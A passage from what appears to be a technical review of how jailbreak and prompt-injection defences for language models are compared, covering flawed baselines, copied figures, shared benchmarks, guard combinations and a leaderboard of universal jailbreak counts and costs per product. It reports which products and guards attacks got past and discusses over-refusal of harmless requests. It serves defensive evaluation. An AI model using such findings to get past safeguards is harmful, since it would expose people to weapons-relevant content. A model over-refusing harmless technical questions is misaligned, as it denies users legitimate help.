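Effect of A against B = effect of A against C − effect of B against C

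Variance of A against B = variance of A against C + variance of B against C

The variances add because each study has its own sampling error, so the indirect estimate is less precise than either direct estimate. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the summed variance on either side of the estimate.

The subtraction cancels anything that shifts the results with and without treatment by the same amount, but not anything that changes the size of the effect. If a drug works better in mild cases, and only A's trial enrolled mild cases, A will look too good. For defences, the model, goals, attacks, number of attempts, judge and threshold can all change the effect, so the method is valid only if the two papers are alike in these respects.

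### Two papers, opposite rankings

Suppose defence A cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 12% in one paper, and defence B cuts it from 20% to 3% in another. The common baseline C is an undefended model. A reader has at least three ways to express each effect, including the odds ratio, which compares successes per failure with and without the defence. Each amounts to a different guess about how B would do in A's test, where A had an ASR of 12%:

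| Measure | A | B | Ahead | B's expected ASR in A's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 48 | 17 | A | 60 − 17 = 43% |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 85% | B | 60 × 0.15 = 9% |
| Odds ratio (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.12 | A | 16% |

Comparing the defences in percentage points is unfair to B, which could have removed at most 20 points. But the two papers don't show that a defence's relative reduction would stay the same with a different baseline.

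Confidence intervals don't show which defence is better, because they cover only sampling error and assume that the chosen measure would be the same in both tests. If each rate comes from a separate sample of 200 goals, A is ahead by 31 percentage points under Bucher's method, with an interval of 21 to 41. On the relative scale, A's ASR is 1.3 times B's, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.4. The first result looks decisive, but the second is compatible with either defence being better.

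The first question is why the undefended rate was three times as high in A's paper. Perhaps A's developers used a model with little safety training, or old attacks that any filter would recognise. The judge can also skew the results. If B's judge wrongly counts 3% of failed attacks as successes, B may have stopped every attack.

### The same method on real detectors

A benchmark from IBM makes it possible to check an indirect comparison against a direct one. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained several small classifiers and ran them alongside published guards. They used two test sets, one with new items from the collections that supplied the training data, and one from collections that the classifiers had not seen. These are the detection rates of ProtectAI's detector and of classifiers based on BERT and GPT-2, two older and fairly small language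 models:

| Test set | ProtectAI | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 21.7% | 91.7% | 85.9% |
| Unfamiliar collections | 55.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |

Suppose one paper had reported only BERT on the familiar collections, another had reported only GPT-2 on the unfamiliar ones, and both had used ProtectAI as the baseline. BERT would lead ProtectAI by 70.0 points and GPT-2 would lead it by 20.4, so comparing those leads would put BERT about 50 points ahead of GPT-2. When the two are compared directly on the same collections, BERT leads GPT-2 by 5.8 points on the familiar ones and trails it by 0.8 on the unfamiliar ones.

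The gap between each trained classifier and ProtectAI depended on the test set, because both classifiers had an advantage over ProtectAI on the familiar collections. Comparing the relative reduction in missed attacks doesn't correct for this. BERT missed 89% fewer attacks than ProtectAI in the first test and GPT-2 missed 45% fewer in the second, which would still suggest a large lead for BERT over GPT-2.

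ProtectAI's detector is also an unreliable baseline for comparing results across papers. Akinrele and Gowda used the same classifier under the name LLM Guard, and it caught almost none of the attacks in their test that included harmless lookalikes, even at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Readers would miss the link between the papers unless they knew that both names refer to the same classifier, and even then they might trust the link too much.

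### Copied figures

Many comparisons lack even a common baseline, because the developer has simply collected rivals' published results. A defence for text passing between language models and outside tools, described in earlier sections, had such a comparison in its first version. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *CASCADE*, listed six rival defences for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One of the six is the combination of signatures, model checks and rules from the section on false positives, which Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*. The main results below come from the text of *CASCADE*, and the last column from its comparison table:

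| Defence | Main result | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Context Injection | 94% effectiveness | Not given |
| MCPShield | 95.3% protection rate | Not given |
| MCP Guardian | Delay of 3 to 4 milliseconds | Not given |
| MindGuard | Average precision above 98.6% | "Low" |
| Signatures, model checks and rules | 71% of attacks blocked with GPT-4 | 91–97% |
| MCP-Guard | F1 of 95.4% | Not given |
| CASCADE | F1 of 74.6% | 6.06% |

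Each row comes from a different test. F1 is the only main result that CASCADE shares with a rival, and its score is 21 points lower than MCP-Guard's. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş instead emphasised the false positive rate, calling CASCADE's 6.06% a significant improvement on the 91–97% reported for the only rival with a figure for this measure.

That number was an error in an early version of the rival's preprint. The current version has a new title and gives block rates of 10%, 5% and 3% for harmless requests. The old range is close to 100% minus these figures, so it may have been the share of harmless requests that the defence let through. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş now cite an FPR of 21.6% for the full combination, which is also far below 91%. But the first version of *CASCADE*, which copied the old range, still reports that the rival blocks nearly all harmless requests.

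CASCADE's own FPR of 6.06% was also misleading. The first version presents it as the result of a three-layer system, but its counts (2,124 attacks and 92 harmless items flagged) are identical to those in the later audit for a set of text rules running alone. The full pipeline's FPR was nearly twice as high when referrals were counted as flags. The published improvement therefore compared an erroneous figure for one defence with a figure for only part of another.

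Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş have since withdrawn the ranking. Their later version keeps a table of rival defences but states that the table "supports no claim of superiority", because they had run none of the six. This is a much better use of copied figures. Readers can learn from a table of published results which defences exist and what their developers tested, as long as the paper doesn't present the numbers as a comparison.

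Published tables can contain errors even outside early preprints of new defences. Zizzo and colleagues give OpenAI's moderation tool a detection rate of 17.1% on the familiar collections and 7.4% on the unfamiliar ones, but 84.5% on the two combined. A combined rate must lie between the two separate rates. The correct one is about 15.5%, which is 100% minus the printed figure, so the flags in that table were apparently reversed. A developer who copied the combined result would credit the tool with more than five times its measured detection rate.

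### Reruns that understate the rival

Running the baseline on the same items as the new defence avoids these errors, but the result depends on how well the developer sets the baseline up. Fomin compared probes with a simple baseline, a Llama model instructed to classify each input as malicious or not. Across four versions of the instructions, the model detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in material a model reads, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

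A developer who tried only the weakest version of the language model judge could truthfully report beating it by 80 points. Fomin published the variation between versions and also compared the probes with this judge and other guards at matched false positive rates. Even at matched rates, the probes had an advantage on attacks that involve tools, because they read the internal state of a model that sees the tool descriptions, while guards such as Llama Guard accept only text in their own format. The probes' lead on these attacks therefore reflects the extra information as well as the quality of the detector.

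A rebuilt baseline can differ greatly from the product it represents. Zizzo and colleagues tested an input check modelled on NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, but they altered the instructions and used Vicuna, an older open model, to carry out the check. It flagged more than 60% of harmless items from the unfamiliar collections. They call it "Nemo inspired", which is an important distinction because an operator could pair the toolkit with a much better model. If a later paper cited the result as the performance of NeMo Guardrails, it would be comparing its defence with a version that few people would choose to run.

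Developers can guard against weak reruns of the baseline by tuning both defences equally. If they try ten sets of instructions for their own defence, they should try ten for the baseline, and choose the best set for each using items that are not in the final test. They can also run the baseline on a benchmark for which its developers published a score. A much lower score suggests that the setup is wrong, although the published score may have been inflated, as explained in the section on public benchmarks.

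### Baselines built for another task

A model can run correctly and still be a poor baseline because it was built for a different task. In the title of the Semalith paper, Addagada claims state-of-the-art detection of prompt injection with 44 times fewer parameters than Llama Guard 3 8B. Addagada calls Llama Guard the "de-facto baseline" for safety filtering, but it is a content moderation model that classifies text by type of harm, and a prompt injection may contain no harmful topic.

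The score in the comparison depends almost entirely on which tests are counted:

| Tests | Semalith ahead |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and similar attacks | 7 of 7 |
| General harm | 1 of 6 |
| All 18 in the main count | 11 of 18 |

The overall count would rise with more injection tests and fall with more tests of general harm, even if neither model changed. Addagada reports this split openly and describes the two models as complementary. That reading is fair, and it makes the comparison in the title much less impressive. The wins against Llama Guard show that a small classifier trained on injections detects more of them than a large model trained on something else.

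Prompt Guard 2 is a more suitable baseline because it does detect injections. Addagada also ran it and found that it flagged 96% of harmless prompts for AI agents, while Semalith flagged none. Prompt Guard would be unusable at that threshold, but the threshold may be the problem, since the same model caught most AgentDojo injections at a false positive rate of 1% in Liu's tests. Comparing Semalith with Prompt Guard at a stricter threshold would have been a harder test, though Semalith might still have done better.

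BELLS has the opposite mismatch, because it tested injection detectors on plain dangerous questions. Shire and Kim are more careful to separate the detectors they trained, the ready-made injection detectors and the broader safety models into different groups. They include Llama Guard to find out whether general safety training helps against injections. Testing a model outside its purpose is reasonable when the aim is to learn how well it does there, but it is misleading to present the result as a victory over the leading guard.

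### Outdated baselines

Older baselines are attractive because their results are easy to find in other papers. But newer defences are usually trained on newer data and start from better language models. Even an unchanged design can improve a great deal when its developer rebuilds it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced a single classifier with a two-stage system, in which a small classifier screens all conversations and a larger one checks those it flags. The new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the old one, but the updated larger classifier alone needed only a third of the old one's computation. The remaining factor of about 1.8 includes the effect of the two-stage design. Comparing only the complete system with the old one would have attributed the updated classifier's savings to the two-stage design.

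The same problem affects detection rates. If a new guard has trained on attacks published in 2026 and the baseline's training ended in 2024, the new guard's higher score may come from the extra two years of examples. To test the method, the developer should retrain the old design on the new data. To help an operator choose a guard today, the developer should compare the new guard with the rival's latest version. A paper that claims both a better method and a better product needs both comparisons.

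The latest version isn't always the strongest on a particular task, though. Given Kang and colleagues' results on data protection law, a developer testing a new guard on violations of that law could make it look excellent by comparing it only with Llama Guard 4 and leaving out Llama Guard 2.

### A developer's own previous version

A company can usually run its own earlier system with the right settings, which removes one common source of weak baselines. The most detailed example is the human testing of Constitutional Classifiers described in the opening section. It compared a new design with a rebuilt version of the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

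The counts, 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the newer one, are small. If both designs were equally weak, each weakness would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the newer design, because that design received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries. About 3.7 of the 15 should then belong to it. The chance of two or fewer is:

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

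This calculation is a conditional binomial test, which treats the total of 15 weaknesses as fixed and considers only how they divide between the two designs. A one-sided p-value of 0.25 is weak evidence. The 95% interval for the newer design's rate runs from about 0.05 to 2.1 times the older one's, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or with a design twice as weak. If the measured rates were the true ones, reliably detecting the difference would take about 2.2 million queries to each system.

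Even this treats the weaknesses as independent, but a tester who finds one successful approach will probably try variations on it, so several weaknesses may come from one idea. The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort, since one tester may send a thousand careless attempts while another spends a day on ten.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that four attacks on the older design obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, and that finding each took 27 hours on average by the testers' own estimates. One attack on the newer design did the same, and finding it took 100 hours. The counts add little evidence of an improvement, because four in 695,000 and one in 226,000 are similar rates. The difference in time is more suggestive, though the 100 hours comes from a single attack. An improvement is also plausible because the older output filter read an answer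 on its own, while the newer classifier reads it together with the prompt and so can recognise harm that is unclear from the answer alone.

The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design and Claude Opus 4 for the newer. Opus 4 might have refused more of the attacks on its own, or given more detailed answers once an attack got through. Cunningham and colleagues reply that Sharma and colleagues had earlier found the classifiers to be the main influence on how well the whole system resists attacks. This makes it less likely that the change of model explains the result, but using both designs with the same model would have tested this directly.

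They then tested two later systems:

| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Classifier reading prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. The same test against the previous design gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045, which is stronger evidence that the newer approach helps. But for the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with scoring guides, and changed the rewards to favour attacks that worked on every question. Some of these changes should have made testers more effective, which would strengthen the case for the newer systems, but the new questions could have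 biased the result in either direction.

A developer with several earlier versions can also choose which one to compare the new system against. According to the abstract, the final system cut computing costs 40-fold. That figure is relative to the second system in the table, which cost 50% more than the previous design. Relative to the previous design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Both reductions are large, and the paper gives the figures needed to calculate them, but a reader of the abstract might assume that the 40-fold saving was over the system Anthropic had used before.

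Comparisons with a developer's own system can also go wrong because two versions share a name for different parts. The later audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compares their text rules alone with the full pipeline, which was supposed to contain the same rules. It contained a different set:

| What ran | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text rules | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| Text rules inside the pipeline | 83.5% | 52.7% |
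| Full pipeline, referrals counted as flags | 94.8% | 11.7% |

The middle row is the correct baseline because it shows the rules that actually ran inside the pipeline. Compared with those rules, the later stages added 11 points of detection and removed most of the false positives. Comparing the first and last rows would instead suggest that the extra stages added 34 points of detection but increased false positives.

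An earlier version is an especially useful baseline for finding what has become worse. Semalith 1.4 had fewer false positives than version 1.3 on harmless prompts for agents, but its F1 on ToxicChat fell from 62.4% to 53.8%. Addagada therefore recommends the older version for moderating conversations. A comparison with Llama Guard alone would not have shown this drop. But beating an earlier version of the same product does not show whether another company's guard, or a much simpler one, would have done better.

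### When simple methods keep up

Simple methods are easy to leave out of a comparison because few people think of them as rivals. The abstract of the workshop version of *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* describes a benchmark of 18 defences in which simple baselines were competitive with many state-of-the-art defences on unfamiliar data. The longer paper covers 15. These are some of its results on 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts from the unfamiliar collections, with FPRs calculated from the published detection rates and precision:

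| Defence | Type | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Large guard model | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| DeBERTa | Small trained classifier | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | Small trained classifier | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| BERT | Small trained classifier | 74.7% | 3.1% |
| SmoothLLM | Repeated, altered prompts to a large model | 55.9% | 19.2% |
| ProtectAI | Ready-made injection detector | 55.1% | 1.5% |
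| Llama Guard 2 | Large guard model | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Random forest | Simple classifier using single words | 39.6% | 0.02% |

GPT-2 had a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate than both ProtectAI and Llama Guard 2. DeBERTa detected nearly as many attacks as Granite Guardian with far fewer false positives, but ranking the two would require comparing them at the same false positive rate. The small classifiers also need only about 0.4 to 0.5 GB of memory, compared with 26 GB for Vicuna, which some of the other defences use.

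Zizzo and colleagues conclude that the random forest, which combines many simple decision rules, generalises poorly. Its detection rate fell from 61.8% on the familiar collections to 39.6% here. But it wrongly flagged only about two of more than 10,000 harmless prompts, so its threshold was extremely strict. Its area under the curve was 0.951, slightly higher than BERT's 0.945. The random forest needs very little compute, and a more lenient threshold might have made it competitive too.

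Public collections may already represent most kinds of jailbreak, in which case small classifiers trained on them are good enough. Or large guard models may handle truly new attacks better, but the available tests contain too few such attacks to show it. Zizzo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The second deserves some weight because the unfamiliar attacks came from only four collections, and public collections of jailbreaks often resemble each other. Some of the competing defences were also built for slightly different tasks. Either way, developers who test an elaborate defence on data of this kind can't assume that its complexity produced a good score.

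Shire and Kim's results support the same conclusion. In the threshold search described earlier, the lowest FPR on harmless security prompts was about 23% for DeBERTa, about 28% for DistilBERT, and 24.1% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The two language models therefore offered almost no improvement over the word-frequency classifier.

### The fewest baselines for a claim of progress

A developer who wants to claim that a defence improves on existing ones needs at least three baselines, tested on the same items with the same judge:

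| Baseline | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same system without the defence | The attacks would have failed anyway |
| A simple method with the same training data and tuning effort | The extra complexity adds nothing |
| The strongest available rival for the same task, rerun at the same FPR | Operators already have something as good |

The developer's previous version can also serve as the baseline if the claim is about improvement over that version, but it can't replace a comparison with an outside defence. A published score can help check that a rerun of the outside defence is working properly. If a rerun is impossible because that defence is private or its developer has withdrawn it, the paper should report this and not rank the new defence against it.

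The baselines that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say they still need fit this scheme: a general-purpose classifier, a ready-made injection detector, and the language model from their own review stage applied to every item. In their tests, that model took about 2.5 seconds per item on a laptop, so running it on all 5,000 items would take about three and a half hours.

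## Shared test protocols and leaderboards

Rerunning several baselines is a lot of work, and the next developer has to repeat it. A common protocol avoids this repetition because one group of testers applies the same goals, attacks, numbers of attempts, judge and harmless items to every defence. In some areas nobody has done this yet. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined six defences for the Model Context Protocol and found that each group of developers had used its own test. One group tested a single server by hand, while another generated 70,448 items and used 5,258 of them. Only three of the six groups reported a usable false positive rate (FPR).

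### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench settled

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks from 2024, gave researchers shared lists of harmful goals and shared judges. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless requests. HarmBench has a longer list of goals and a language model that judges the answers. Luo and Han found that only 13.5% of the 200 HarmBench goals they used overlap with JailbreakBench.

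Two groups that use the same goals and judge can still get different results for the same defence. Researchers who use either benchmark have not agreed on how many attempts an attacker gets, and they calculate the attack success rate (ASR) in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a HarmBench finding that the measured ASR falls as models produce more text, so testers who set different length limits may get different results.

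The benchmarks also leave most of the testing on harmless requests to the tester. A system that refuses everything would stop every attack in HarmBench. JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests would expose such a system, but they are too few to measure a low FPR. A guard that flagged none of them could still have an FPR of about 3%. Neither benchmark fixes the FPR at which a guard must run, so one developer can test a strict setting and another a lenient one.

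### Security, efficiency and utility

Wang, Ji and colleagues include harmless use in their survey of guardrails, their name for guards and filters around a model. They measure each guardrail on three axes:

| Axis | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Security | ASR | Share of attacks that get a harmful answer past both guard and model |
| | Pass guardrail rate | Share of attacks that the guard lets through |
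| Efficiency | Extra delay | Average response time with the guard, minus the time without it |
| | Extra memory | Peak GPU memory with the guard, minus the peak without it |
| Utility | FPR | Share of harmless queries that the guard blocks |

Having both security metrics helps an operator who wants to use the guard with another model, because the attack success rate also depends on how often the model itself refuses.

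### From 15 defences to three combinations

Luo and Han published the most detailed of these studies in September 2026. Their framework is called CASCADE but has nothing to do with the audited defence of that name. They wanted to know which defences work well together, and 15 defences can form more than 32,000 combinations even if their order doesn't matter. They narrowed the choice in four steps:

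1. They sorted 19 attacks into five groups and ran them on six undefended models, with the same number of attempts for every attack in a group. They kept five attacks that worked well. They dropped one whole group because its attacks did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.
2. They measured how input guards, changes to the prompt and output guards affected answers to ordinary instructions. For each type of defence, they kept the four least damaging options of each size (single defences, pairs and so on).
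3. They ran the remaining options against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with the same numbers of attempts as before. They then picked options that suited operators who care most about security, answer quality or memory.
4. They joined these picks across the three types, repeated both tests, and recommended three combinations.

They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. They ranked the options because AlpacaEval scores are relative, which would make a fixed limit on quality loss, such as 10%, hard to justify.

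The defences are comparable with each other because each faces the same five attacks with the same numbers of attempts. But the selection rules also affect the results. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered answer quality by 16.6% as an output guard, so Luo and Han excluded it before testing it against any attacks. They chose the attacks on undefended models, so they may have missed an attack that works especially well against one defence. They considered choosing attacks for each defence but thought this would look like cherry-picking. They also acknowledge that two options that are mediocre alone might have worked well together.

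### What the combinations achieved

For each attack, Luo and Han calculated the percentage by which a defence lowered the ASR, then averaged these reductions:

| Defence | Average ASR reduction | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 on prompts | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts* | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 83.7% | −7.4% |
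| Two guards on prompts, two on answers* | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two guards on prompts, a safety reminder, three guards on answers* | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The asterisks mark the three recommendations. In the last two rows, the prompt guards are Prompt Guard 2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

A combination rejects whatever any of its guards rejects, so adding a guard has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for rejection. The higher reductions could therefore come simply from rejecting more. That seems unlikely to fully explain the result for Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to WildGuard raised the reduction by almost seven points with no further loss of answer quality, so the two guards seem to catch different attacks.

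Adding defences did not always help. When Luo and Han put a safety reminder in front of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the average reduction stayed at 83.7%, but the loss of quality grew from 7.4% to 9.2%. In the largest combination, tested with 100 goals on each of two models, the reminder cut one attack's successes from 34 to 11 but raised another's from 2 to 12.

The largest combination added 2.16 seconds to the average response time, and the two-guard combination reduced it by 0.02 seconds. Guards can shorten the average because a rejected request needs no long answer. Luo and Han timed the systems on ordinary instructions, so a guard that wrongly rejected more of them could appear faster.

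### What an average reduction can hide

Luo and Han then tested their recommendations on two newer models with the 200 HarmBench goals. These are the ASRs for GPT-5.4-mini:

| | No defence | Guards on prompts and answers | Two guards on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 74.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack 2 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Attack 3 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack 4 | 7.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Attack 5 | 52.0% | 0% | 21.5% |
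| **Average reduction** | | **92.3%** | **90.4%** |
| **Average remaining ASR** | **28.1%** | **0.3%** | **4.4%** |

The two combinations are less than two points apart in average reduction, but the average remaining ASR is about 15 times as high with the prompt guards alone. The two measures differ so much because attack 2 succeeded on only four goals without a defence. Its one remaining success against the first combination therefore counts as a quarter of the original successes and lowers that combination's average reduction by five points. Attack 5 still succeeded on 43 goals against the prompt guards, which lowers their average reduction by about eight points.

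On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same prompt guards reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 84.8%, but one attack still succeeded on 57% of goals. An attacker who can try all five attacks will use that one, so operators should look at the highest remaining ASR as well as the average.

The two measures of harmless use also give conflicting results. On AlpacaEval, the prompt guards lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score the most, by 6.3%, while the largest combination raised it by 1.4%. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the prompt guards wrongly rejected three and the largest combination rejected 19. Luo and Han explain many of the 19 as extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. That may be right, but they used AlpacaEval alone to decide which defences to keep, and might have kept others if they had used XSTest.

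### Where the studies agree and where their rankings differ

Luo and Han point out that earlier comparisons also found no defence that was best everywhere. PandaGuard, a 2025 study, tested 9 defences against 19 attacks, and Wang and colleagues tested 9 guardrails against 9 attacks.

Luo and Han's results show that a defence's effectiveness can vary widely between attacks. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut one attack's ASR on Vicuna from 93% to 1% but did not lower the ASR of the other four. A developer who had tested only that attack could have reported a 99% reduction in ASR.

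It would be surprising if one defence did win on every attack and every axis, so this agreement gives an operator little help in choosing. The studies are less reliable on that question. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final answers in English and Chinese. The table compares their scores for final answers with Luo and Han's results for the same guards on the output side:

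| Guard | F1 on final answers, Wu and colleagues | Average ASR reduction, Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 86.1% | 15.8% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 66.0% | 67.0% |

WildGuard scored slightly higher than Llama Guard 3 in both studies. XGuard scored highest of all 18 guards in one study, but in the other it scored lowest of the output guards that reached the attack tests.

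F1 and ASR reduction are different measures, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Repeated attempts don't explain it either, because even in a single run, two of Luo and Han's five attacks succeeded about as often with XGuard as without it. Wu and colleagues also included ten kinds of attack. Their labels came from a vote of three language models, which may have favoured guards that classify in a similar way. The wording of Luo and Han's attacks may also have caused XGuard to misclassify them, or one of the groups may have set it up badly. Running both setups on the same stored answers would narrow down the possible causes.

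Rankings also change with the type and language of the text a guard classifies. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PolyGuard has the highest F1 on prompts and XGuard the highest on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 falls from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on reasoning. Llama Guard 3 scores higher than Llama Guard 2 on English prompts (73.1% against 69.3%) but lower on Chinese ones (73.3% against 74.5%).

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

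The nonprofit FAR.AI compares finished products instead of separate defences. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the first results, from July 2026, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

The attacks faced 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the testers ran each attack in up to three stages:

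1. They tried it on 8 goals per domain and continued in the domains where it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried it on 24 other goals and continued if it worked on at least half.
3. They ran it on all 72 goals and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

An attack counts in the totals if it is universal in at least one domain:

| Product | Random attacks (1,000) | Expert's attacks (500) | Cost to find one at random |
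|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of products is far too large to be due to chance. The attacker's skill also matters a lot. Each of the expert's attacks was about 12 times as likely as a random attack to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini.

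By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of random combinations could be universal against Claude or GPT even though the testers found none in 1,000. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The 75% cut-off also hides partial failures, because an attack that works on 53 of the 72 goals in every domain does not count as universal. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers, which they say can be especially effective against the strongest products.

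Judge errors raise the cut-off further. Three automated judges had to agree that an attack had worked, and in a check against human labels they missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. But the testers had balanced most of the checked sample between apparent successes and apparent failures, which affects the miss rate. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, people found about 28% of the apparent failures harmful. At that rate, an attack that scored 75% would really work on about 80% of goals.

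This matters most for biology, where the testers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four products. The evaluators missed a third of successful biological attacks, so a perfect attack might score only 67%. Some attacks must have scored higher, since ten in the expert's set were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Blocking is probably the main reason the testers found no universal jailbreaks in biology. When they sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, all four products rejected more than 80% of them before the model produced an answer.

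According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a $58 attack obtained harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report does not support this claim, because it lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What the dollar figures mean

The costs depend heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, there are three:

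| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Money spent on testing, divided by universal jailbreaks found | $24 |
| An attacker who tries each combination on 8 goals first, and continues only with promising ones | $206 |
| An attacker who tests every combination on 103 goals | $954 |

The second and third methods also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are worth less than ten different ideas. All three methods rank the products in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. Timm and colleagues add that all the prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software.

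The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends largely on the testing budget. If a test finds no universal jailbreaks, the rule of three still allows for up to about three in a set of combinations that size. At that rate, an attacker trying combinations at random would need about a third as many tries as the test, on average, to find one, and the bound is the cost of those tries. Testing ten times as many combinations without success would raise the bound about tenfold, even if the product hadn't changed. The technical report gives the same bound of $14,200 for all four products in biology, so the bound can't show which of them is safest in that area.

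FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is based on comparing the $58 from the simplest method with this bound. When the second method is used for both, Grok's median cost across the five domains is $164, and the bound is about 87 times as high.

### Harmless requests on the leaderboard

The leaderboard does not measure over-refusal. A product that rejected every question about chemistry, biology or computer security would get a perfect score, and the published results would not show that students and security engineers could no longer use it.

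In the report's test of the harmful goals without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 rejected every request before the model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected at most 2.8% of the chemical requests at that point but gave no harmful answer to any of them, so a later safeguard or the model itself must have stopped the rest. The two products can therefore both produce zero harmful answers for different reasons. Blocking every request before the model answers is the right result for harmful goals, but a chemist would also want to know how many harmless requests are blocked this way.

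FAR.AI could measure how often each product refuses harmless questions without changing its attacks. It would need such questions from each of the five domains, ideally supplied by people who work in them, and would have to send them to each product in the same week as the attacks. The leaderboard could then show this refusal rate beside the number of universal jailbreaks.

### Objections to leaderboards

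A public ranking gives developers a reason to fix the tested attacks and little else. FAR.AI responsibly sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their products, but a better score in the next round could mean that a company has only blocked the tested combinations. FAR.AI can check for this because it has held some attacks back. If a product improves on the published components but not on the hidden ones, its developers have probably fixed only what they were shown.

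Even narrow fixes have some value here, because most of the components are available to anyone who looks for them. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum that a product should meet, so developers can reasonably aim at the test, but it would be a mistake to treat a pass as proof of safety.

Any ranking also involves a choice of weights. For GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han's largest combination had an average ASR reduction of 100% and an FPR on XSTest of 7.6%, and the two prompt guards had 90.4% and 1.2%. Suppose a leaderboard subtracts k points for each percentage point of FPR:

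- Largest combination: 100 − 7.6k
- Two prompt guards: 90.4 − 1.2k

The scores are equal when k is 1.5. The largest combination scores higher below that value, and the prompt guards score higher above it. No experiment can determine k, because it depends on how much each kind of error harms a particular operator. Luo and Han avoid a single total by making separate recommendations for different priorities, although their average reduction still gives every attack the same weight. FAR.AI's total is also weighted, since FAR.AI counts a universal jailbreak once whether it works in one domain or all five. Publishing the separate figures lets readers choose other weights, and FAR.AI does give the counts by domain.

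Closed products are harder to compare because outsiders can send requests to Claude or Gemini but can't remove a filter or change its threshold. They can't tell whether an improvement came from a new filter or from better safety training, so a rival developer can't learn which method to copy. Providers may also treat testers differently from other users. Luo and Han mention that providers can apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so the same test could give different results if it were repeated the next day.

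For someone choosing a product, testing the complete product is still the right approach, because that is what they will use. Only the company can show what each part contributes, by publishing results with and without that part. Outsiders can then check the figure for the complete product.

### Two sets of reporting rules

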